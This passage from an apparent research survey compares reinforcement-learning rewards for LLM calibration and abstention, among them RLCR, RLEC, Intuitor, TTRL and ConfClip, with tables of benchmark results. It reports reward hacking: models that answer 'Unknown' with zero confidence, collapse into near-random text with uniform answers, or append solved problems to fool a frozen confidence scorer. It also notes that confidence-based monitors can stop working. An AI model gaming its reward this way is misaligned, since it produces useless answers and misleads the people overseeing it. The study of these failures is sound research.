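The two faulty rewards caused the largest relative losses in accuracy on the hard questions, where the model's chance of being right is most likely to be below the break-even point. That point is 50% for the doubled squared error and about 65% for the log penalty. Tan and colleagues found replies such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. Under both rewards, accuracy fell to practically zero on a set of difficult maths problems but hardly fell on the original HotpotQA, where the model gets about two thirds of the questions right.

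Keeping the stated confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 limits the log penalty, and a small enough weight on the calibration term then makes the reward safe. In these experiments, a log reward with a weight of about 0.19 caused no deliberate failure. The danger therefore depends on how heavily calibration counts relative to correctness, and a developer who doubles the calibration term to get better calibration scores can make the model's answers worse.

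Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that satisfy the conditions but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. As expected, models trained with a heavier penalty on overconfidence stated lower confidence. But satisfying the conditions didn't always protect accuracy. The model trained with the strongest pull towards underconfidence solved only 33% of the easier problems in the difficult maths set, compared with 53% for the model rewarded only for correctness. The proof describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

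### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six new tasks, including trivia, maths and science. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with other ways of getting a confidence estimate from the RLVR model.

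| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | New tasks, accuracy | New tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probabilities of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| RLVR with a separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
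| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model had an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by claiming certainty on every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 shows that its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The improvement in ranking was smaller. The RLVR model's token probabilities were badly calibrated, but they ranked its answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence ranked its own. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that stated 0.62 for every answer would have scored about 0.235. Much of RLCR's gain over RLVR therefore came from no longer claiming certainty, and a smaller part came from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

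On the new tasks, ordinary RLVR raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21, which is still a large average gap between confidence and accuracy. Some of the good calibration included in these averages is accidental. On CommonsenseQA, where every method gets about 90% right, the RLVR model looks well calibrated because it states 85% to 100% confidence on everything.

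The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of possible errors did. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per question instead of 249.

When Damani and colleagues continued training the RLVR model for calibration alone, with only the Brier score as reward, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Restricting the training to the analysis and the confidence figure prevented this and kept accuracy at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08.

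An ECE as low as 0.03 may be unusual. RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on maths problems, its ECE on maths was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR. The RLCR model's stated confidences could also contradict each other. When the researchers sampled several different answers to one question, at most one of which could be right, the model's confidences in them added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on new tasks.

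### The cost in accuracy

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison with three models trained on maths. The table shows average accuracy over six maths tests and average ECE over six other tasks.

| Model | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: RL-ARC | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | ECE: RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
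| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

RLCR again improved calibration greatly, but it lost accuracy on every model. The differences for the two Qwen models could be chance, because two of the six tests are AIME exams with 30 problems each, and a single problem on one of them changes the average by more than half a point. The Llama model's loss of 7 points is harder to attribute to chance. The reward may contribute to these losses, because it rewards improvement on the hardest questions less than RLVR does. An accurate report earns s², so raising the chance of success s on a hard question from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, whereas RLVR would add 0.10.

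RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's own method, also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. If the answer is correct, the reward falls with the squared gap between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it falls with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. In their tests, RL-ARC recovered some of the lost accuracy and gave a lower ECE than RLCR.

The extra terms can also push the stated confidence below the true chance that the answer is correct, which the ECE doesn't reveal. If both terms have the same weight λ, the reward is highest when the stated confidence is s/(1 + λs(1 − s)), where s is the true chance. With a weight of 0.5, the best report for an answer with a 60% chance is about 0.54. Since the RLCR models were overconfident on new tasks, lowering their stated confidence would reduce their ECE even if they had learned nothing more about their errors. The AUROCs on those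 tasks fit this explanation. They were the same for both methods on Qwen2.5-7B (0.54) and Llama (0.64), and slightly higher for RL-ARC on Qwen3-8B (0.69 compared with 0.66).

### Putting the confidence target in the prompt

A confidence target in the prompt lets the model decide whether to answer, a decision that a model trained with RLCR leaves to someone else. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model directly to make this decision. For each question, they drew a target p at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and scored the reply by the confidence-target rule, which deducts p/(1 − p) points for a wrong answer.

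This didn't work, because Qwen3-4B abstained about equally often whatever the target was. It abstained too much at a target of 0, where wrong guesses aren't penalized, and was overconfident at a target of 1. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise from training on many targets at once, and switched to having the model state its confidence.

The reward they then derived turned out to be the same as RLCR's. Suppose a program shows an answer whenever the model's stated confidence q is at least a target p. A shown answer scores 1 − p if it is right and −p if it is wrong, which are the confidence-target rule's rewards multiplied by 1 − p. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the score is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these values gives RLCR's reward. RLCR can therefore be seen as training for every target at once, with a program applying the target afterwards.

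### Why the penalty disappeared

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traces the failure more specifically to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It presents a method called RLEC that avoids the failure.

Suppose a group has six correct answers and two wrong ones. At a target of 0.5, each wrong answer scores −1, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. At a target of 0.9, each wrong answer scores −9, the average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33. The wrong answers are five times as far below the average, but the standard deviation is also five times as large, so their advantage is −1.73 in both cases.

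The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a fraction ρ of the answers gets the higher reward, their advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the others' are −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), whatever the rewards are. In a group of abstentions and wrong answers, training therefore favours abstaining just as strongly at a target of 0.1 as at 0.9. Groups whose answers all earn the same reward provide no signal. Only groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention can preserve the size of the penalty. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Drawing 16 answers per question instead of 8 did not solve the problem.

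TruthRL also uses GRPO, so the size of its penalty matters only in the same rare groups. This may be one reason its models didn't follow the 0.5 rule.

### The three changes in RLEC

RLEC first stops dividing by the standard deviation and only subtracts the average. In the example, the advantage of a wrong answer is then −1.5 at a target of 0.5 and −7.5 at a target of 0.9.

This gives questions with high targets much more influence on training than the others, so RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)ᵇ, where b is between 0 and 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so the model should still answer exactly when its chance of being right is above p.

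The third change is to raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Penalties keep their full size at b = 0, which helps the model learn to distinguish the targets. Raising b to 1 limits each penalty to at most 1 point, which makes training more stable. But a correct answer then always scores 1 point more than a wrong one, so the target no longer makes a difference in groups that contain only correct and wrong answers.

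| Effect on a wrong answer (six of eight answers correct) | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the original rule | −1 | −9 |
| Advantage with GRPO | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Advantage in RLEC, b = 0 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Advantage in RLEC, b = 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The evidence for removing the division is good. When He and colleagues restored it and changed nothing else, the model again abstained equally often at every target. The model also failed to distinguish the targets when b was fixed at 1, and its abstention rate swung sharply during training when b was fixed at 0.

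The case for the gradual increase is weaker. A model trained with b fixed at 0.5 took longer to learn to distinguish the targets, but ended up closer to them than the model trained with the gradual increase. The latter was slightly more accurate when it had to answer every question (57.4% compared with 57.2%). He and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small may not be repeatable.

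### Did accuracy reach the target?

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems and on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The targets in training ranged from 0 to 0.9, so the largest penalty was 9 points. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks.

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, and correct answers from 55% to 41%. The target had little effect on models trained with RLVR, TruthRL's reward or the earlier method of Wu and colleagues.

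Accuracy was far above the target at 0.1 and below it at 0.9. It rose only slightly with the target, by about 1.6 points for each extra 10 points of target. That is not much more than the one point that Kumaran and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, which had no such training, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions.

The averages also combine benchmarks where the model did well with others where it failed. The next table shows how far accuracy on answered questions fell short of the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. Targets the model met or exceeded count as a shortfall of zero.

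| Benchmark | Accuracy when it must answer, RLEC 30B | Shortfall, RLVR 30B | Shortfall, RLEC 4B | Shortfall, RLEC 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 78.6% | 1.4 points | 0 | 0.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 76.7% | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 3.8 points | 1.0 point | 0.9 points |
| GPQA | 47.1% | 10.8 points | 15.7 points | 7.2 points |
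| AIME 2024 | 27.3% | 22.1 points | 9.0 points | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 26.5 points | 25.9 points | 20.9 points |
| SimpleQA Verified | 8.3% | 37.2 points | 38.1 points | 36.8 points |

A model needs no skill at abstaining to meet the targets on GSM8K, because it can answer every question and be right more than 90% of the time. The best result is on AIME, where the larger model could solve only about a quarter of the problems but abstained on enough of the others to meet every target.

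RLEC largely failed on the two tests of obscure facts, where users most need a model to say that it doesn't know. The ten targets average 45 points, so a shortfall of 36.8 points on SimpleQA Verified means that only about 9% of the larger model's answers were right, hardly more than the 8.3% it got when it had to answer everything. Its overall score shows that it abstained on a large share of these questions, but it seems to have chosen them almost at random. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions come from missing knowledge, which makes confidence less useful for separating questions the model can answer from those it can't.

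### A number or a decision

He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR by showing RLCR's answers only when its stated confidence was at least as high as the target. On the smaller model, RLEC had a much lower shortfall over all questions combined, 1.3 points compared with 9.0. But this difference mostly reflects a scoring convention that counts a model's accuracy as zero at any target where it answers nothing. A model that met every target up to 0.8 and answered nothing at 0.9 would have an average shortfall of exactly 9.0 points, which is what RLCR had overall and on four of the eight benchmarks. RLCR was probably too cautious ever to state 0.9, and the measure counts this caution as severe overconfidence.

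A fairer measure gives 1 − p points for a correct answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then averages the score over the targets. On this measure, RLCR did better with the smaller model (0.235 compared with 0.214 over all questions) and RLEC did better with the larger one (0.261 compared with 0.236). When both methods answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar, so neither seems clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

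RLCR and RLEC differ more in how a developer can use them. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.85 has the same effect as one of 0.9. RLEC responded to smaller changes in the target. On AIME problems, with 1,024 samples per target, abstention rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of 0.01. This continued up to 0.95, which is beyond the range used in training. At low targets, abstention removed many wrong answers and almost no correct ones.

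RLEC also needs no separate program to apply the cut-off, which is convenient for a user who wants either a reliable answer or none. But it has to generate a new reply for each target. With RLCR, a developer can apply any number of cut-offs to one answer, pass doubtful answers to a stronger model, or weight answers in a vote by their stated confidence. Damani and colleagues found that this weighted voting was more accurate than a plain majority vote, on average over HotpotQA and the six new tasks.

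## Using a model's own confidence as its reward

RLCR and RLEC both need questions with known answers, because their rewards depend on whether the model was right. Answer keys take a lot of work to write and don't exist for unsolved problems. Several research groups have therefore tried rewarding the model for being confident instead. Confident answers are right more often than less confident ones, so a model that learns to favour them might become more accurate.

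### Intuitor

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, which runs GRPO with each response's self-certainty as its reward, so no program checks the answers. Self-certainty measures how far token probabilities are from uniform, and Kang and colleagues had already used it to pick the best of N samples. Training makes a response more likely if its self-certainty is above the average for its group.

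Unlike right-or-wrong rewards, self-certainty scores almost always differ within a group, so nearly every group changes the model. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, a group whose scores differ by hundredths has as much influence as one whose scores differ widely.

The researchers trained base versions of Qwen2.5 on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. For the smaller models, one pass through the problems took 58 updates, with seven responses per problem. For comparison, they also trained the same models using known answers, and trained the 3-billion-parameter model using the most common answer in each group of responses instead of the known answer. LiveCodeBench tests how well a model writes programs, and CRUXEval-O tests how well it predicts a program's output.

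| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| 3B | Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| 3B | Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| 3B | Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| 7B | Before training | 55.3% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| 7B | Known answers | 82.9% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 53.8% |
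| 7B | Self-certainty | 87.3% | 75.0% | 19.0% | 57.4% |
| 14B | Before training | 75.1% | 67.4% | 22.0% | 49.1% |
| 14B | Known answers | 91.7% | 75.8% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| 14B | Self-certainty | 92.3% | 77.0% | 30.0% | 56.0% |

On maths, the 3B model improved about three quarters as much as it did when trained with known answers, and the larger models did at least as well as with known answers. The 3B model also became much better at writing programs after training only on maths, which it did not do with known answers. But this advantage on LiveCodeBench disappeared in the larger models, and it depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, the 3B model scored 8.1%, lower than before training. The lead on CRUXEval-O was more consistent.

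Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained similar models with confidence rewards and found that the early gains came mainly from following instructions better, while reasoning improved only a little.

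### Other confidence rewards

Other methods use the same idea with a different measure of confidence.

| Method | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| RENT and EM-RL | Low entropy of the token probabilities, averaged over the response |
| EM-RL, another version | High log probability of the generated tokens |
| RLSC | High probability of the whole response |
| Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) | A final answer that matches the most common one among the samples |
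| EMPO | An answer whose meaning many of the samples share |

An entropy reward favours responses in which the model was confident about each next token. EMPO groups sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and rewards each one according to its group's share of the total.

TTRL takes its name from training on the test questions themselves, without their answers. If the model answers "Canberra" in five of eight samples and "Sydney" in three, each "Canberra" gets a reward of 1 and each "Sydney" gets 0. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward on ordinary training questions. Computing the reward takes little extra computation because reinforcement learning already draws many samples per question.

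### Why it can work

All these rewards sharpen the model's distribution, which means they shift probability towards the answers it already gives most often. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On another question, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Training raises both 60% probabilities to 100%. The model then always gets the first question right and the second wrong, so its average accuracy remains 50%.

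Sharpening raises accuracy when questions of the first kind are more common. If they make up seven in ten, accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. A majority vote over many samples would have reached 70% before training. Sharpening adds no knowledge, but it lets the model reach the same accuracy with a single answer.

Rewarding a model for its own confidence also damages its calibration. Before training, the model's most common answers had a confidence of 0.6 and were right on 70% of the questions, a gap of 0.10. After training, their confidence was 1 and their accuracy was still 70%, so the gap grew to 0.30.

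He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how fast this happens with a majority-vote reward. Let p be the probability of the most common answer, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. A complete update, which training only approaches, would change p to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.80 after one update, then 0.92, then 0.97. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

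He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using the log-probability reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

In another test, they trained the model on six problems whose highest-reward samples were mostly wrong, again separately on each problem. The model still learned to solve two other problems. This is weak evidence that the training generalises, because the model's answers to the same two problems had also changed from wrong to right in the first test.

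### Accuracy that rises and then falls

With longer training, accuracy usually falls. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition-style problems. At first, accuracy on other tests rose as fast as it did when training used known answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final performance from training with known answers, and then collapsed. The model ended up writing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

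That behaviour earns the highest possible reward because the samples always agree. Sharpening alone can't explain the collapse, because if each question kept its original majority answer, accuracy would level off near that of a majority vote. In a collapse, the majority answers change, including correct ones.

The measure of confidence affects how a model fails. He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each one:

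- **Short responses.** Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too brief, because that probability shrinks with every added token.
- **Repetition.** The two entropy-based rewards led the model to pad its responses with repeated text. If 100 tokens average 0.5 nats, adding 400 easily predicted tokens at 0.01 nats each lowers the average to 0.11.
- **Gradual decline.** Self-certainty and majority voting held up longest and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

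Even with the most stable settings found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Intuitor's published runs are much shorter, so their stability is weak evidence of how it would behave in longer training. In one comparison over two passes through MATH, Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor stayed near its peak while an entropy reward led to a steady decline. But *No Free Lunch* reports that accuracy usually started falling after about 20 updates with the rewards it tested, which included self-certainty. In some cases, accuracy fell below its starting level.

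The results also depend on the training settings. With Zhao and colleagues' original settings, the 7B model solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one, so they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and draw more responses per problem.

*No Free Lunch* suggests a reason for the decline. As entropy fell, the models used words such as "but" and "wait" less often. These words often introduce a correction or a further step. They tend to appear where the model is uncertain what comes next, so a reward for certainty discourages them.

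### Dependence on the starting model

A confidence reward can only build on what the model already does well. In experiments by He et al., training failed by update 40 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B, while an instruction-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. They also tracked how often the majority-vote reward agreed with the reward an answer key would have given. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, agreement fell to nearly zero by update 200, but it stayed above 80% for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

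*No Free Lunch* found that instruction-tuned models gained little from confidence rewards. The two findings are compatible because further training makes a model more certain, which leaves less room for sharpening, but can also make its preferred answers more reliable, which delays collapse.

How long a model trains before collapsing may help predict how much it would improve if trained with known answers. Among seven models that He and colleagues tested, those that collapsed later also improved more with known answers. Measuring the point of collapse took less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs. He and colleagues define collapse as the point where agreement with the answer key falls below 1%, yet they say the test needs no answer key.

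Some models improve even when the reward carries no information about correctness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which such spurious rewards improved certain models' maths, apparently by bringing out reasoning patterns learned in pretraining. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) adds that gains can also come from contamination, where a model's training data included test questions, and says it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

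Zhao and colleagues addressed both concerns. When they gave Qwen2.5-3B rewards of 0 or 1 at random, its performance fell sharply, so random rewards can't account for Intuitor's gains on that model. They also used Intuitor to train OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public, which makes contamination easier to rule out. Its MATH accuracy rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, close to the 37.4% it reached when rewarded for matching known answers. Its scores on the two programming tests showed little or no improvement, so the transfer from maths to code seen in Qwen doesn't extend to every model.

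### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking the model's accuracy during training on a small set of questions with known answers, and keeping the version that scores highest. This still requires some known answers, but far fewer than ordinary training.

Training on fewer questions also helps prevent collapse. He and colleagues used the majority-vote reward to train on random subsets of DAPO for 600 updates each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Training on a test set of 40 problems from a maths competition was also stable, and it improved accuracy on those problems and on a second competition. This supports TTRL's use on small test sets.

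Stability doesn't mean that the model learned correct answers. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. The model became more consistent in its wrong answers to those problems, yet its accuracy on two other tests improved. The improvement must have come from something other than the answers, perhaps better formatting.

Other repairs try to make the reward more reliable:

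- *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses answers to a rephrased version of each question. The accuracy of its votes stayed stable on three Qwen models, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply.
- COMPASS, which Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, gives confident responses more weight in the vote. It lowers the reward if the most confident response disagrees with the winner. If the winner's most confident supporter scores 0.6 and a dissenter scores 0.8, agreeing with the winner earns 0.75 instead of 1. A separate reward encourages decisive choices at uncertain points in the reasoning. Xing and colleagues report consistent gains across models and tasks.

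Neither method can correct a wrong answer that the model gives confidently however the question is worded. Correcting such an error requires information from outside the model. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that can combine confidence rewards with a limited number of known answers. It reports that some configurations using only 10% of the labels beat full supervision on standard benchmarks.

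When Zhao and colleagues averaged the advantages from self-certainty and known answers, the model did slightly worse than with known answers alone. But training with self-certainty for one pass and known answers for the next gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with known answers. Confidence may therefore be more useful as preparation for ordinary training than as a replacement for it.

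He and colleagues also had models judge their own solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle, and used the verdict as the reward. This is close to rewarding P(True), and it worked much better than an entropy reward. Around update 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it began to exploit its own judging, but their accuracy then recovered. The result may not carry over to harder tasks, because checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic. The base model also succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts they tried, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

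### Confidence as a weight on correctness

*CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still checks responses against known answers and uses confidence only to adjust the size of the reward. Confidence, s, is the probability of the response, adjusted for length. A correct response gets a reward of s and a wrong one gets −s, so confident mistakes, which Intuitor would reward, get the largest penalties.

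This reward caused a different kind of collapse. Suppose a group of eight responses has one correct response with a confidence of 0.9, five wrong ones at 0.9 and two wrong ones at 0.3. The average reward is −0.525. The two wrong responses with a confidence of 0.3 get a reward of −0.3, which is above average, so training makes them more likely. The model then learns to give wrong answers with low confidence.

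ConfClip prevents this by treating any confidence below 0.8 as 0.8. The low-confidence mistakes then earn −0.8, which is below the average of −0.65, so training discourages them. The fix is incomplete because, in a group with no correct response, the least confident mistake can still earn an above-average reward, and dividing by the standard deviation can make its advantage large.

| Model and reward | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
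|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness only | 63.1% | 78.4% | 1.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ConfClip | 64.3% | 79.2% | 5.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 71.5% | 82.3% | 6.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ConfClip | 72.4% | 85.2% | 6.5% | 50.2% |

The gains are mostly small, and AIME has only 30 problems. ConfClip also shortened the responses late in training.

Although the reward takes correctness into account, it doesn't train the model to be calibrated. If a response has probability p of being right, its expected reward before clipping is (2p − 1)s. This is highest at full confidence when p is above 0.5 and at zero confidence when p is below 0.5. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving a confidence of 1 to a response with a 60% chance of being right, the same exaggeration that an improper scoring rule encourages.

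### Monitoring a model trained on its own confidence

A developer who rewards a model's confidence may also want to use that confidence later to flag doubtful answers. Zhao and colleagues found that this can still work after brief training. Their method, Intuitor, raised self-certainty on both right and wrong MATH500 responses, but self-certainty still distinguished right responses from wrong ones better than it did after training with known answers.

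With longer training, a model's confidence can become misleading. In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, agreement among samples jumped just as accuracy fell, so anyone monitoring only agreement would have thought the model was improving. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.8 in its right answers and 0.6 in its wrong ones, so that a cut-off of 0.7 separates them perfectly. If training raises both values to 1, no cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones. A cascade would then stop escalating questions, and a semantic entropy detector would stop flagging answers.

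A model can learn to exploit a confidence reward even when a separate, frozen model computes it. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to score self-certainty, the trained model learned within about 100 updates to add an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this in their test.

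Monitoring a different confidence measure may not help much either. *No Free Lunch* shows that rewards based on self-certainty, token entropy and response probability all reduce the entropy of the model's outputs, so training on one is likely to distort the others. Answers from a different model, or a small set of questions with known answers, provide a more independent check.

Developers can also measure, without an answer key, how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues saw this distance rise sharply when the model collapsed. But a safe limit is hard to set in advance. In He and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on 32 problems remained stable, while the one trained on 512 collapsed after moving only about twice as far.
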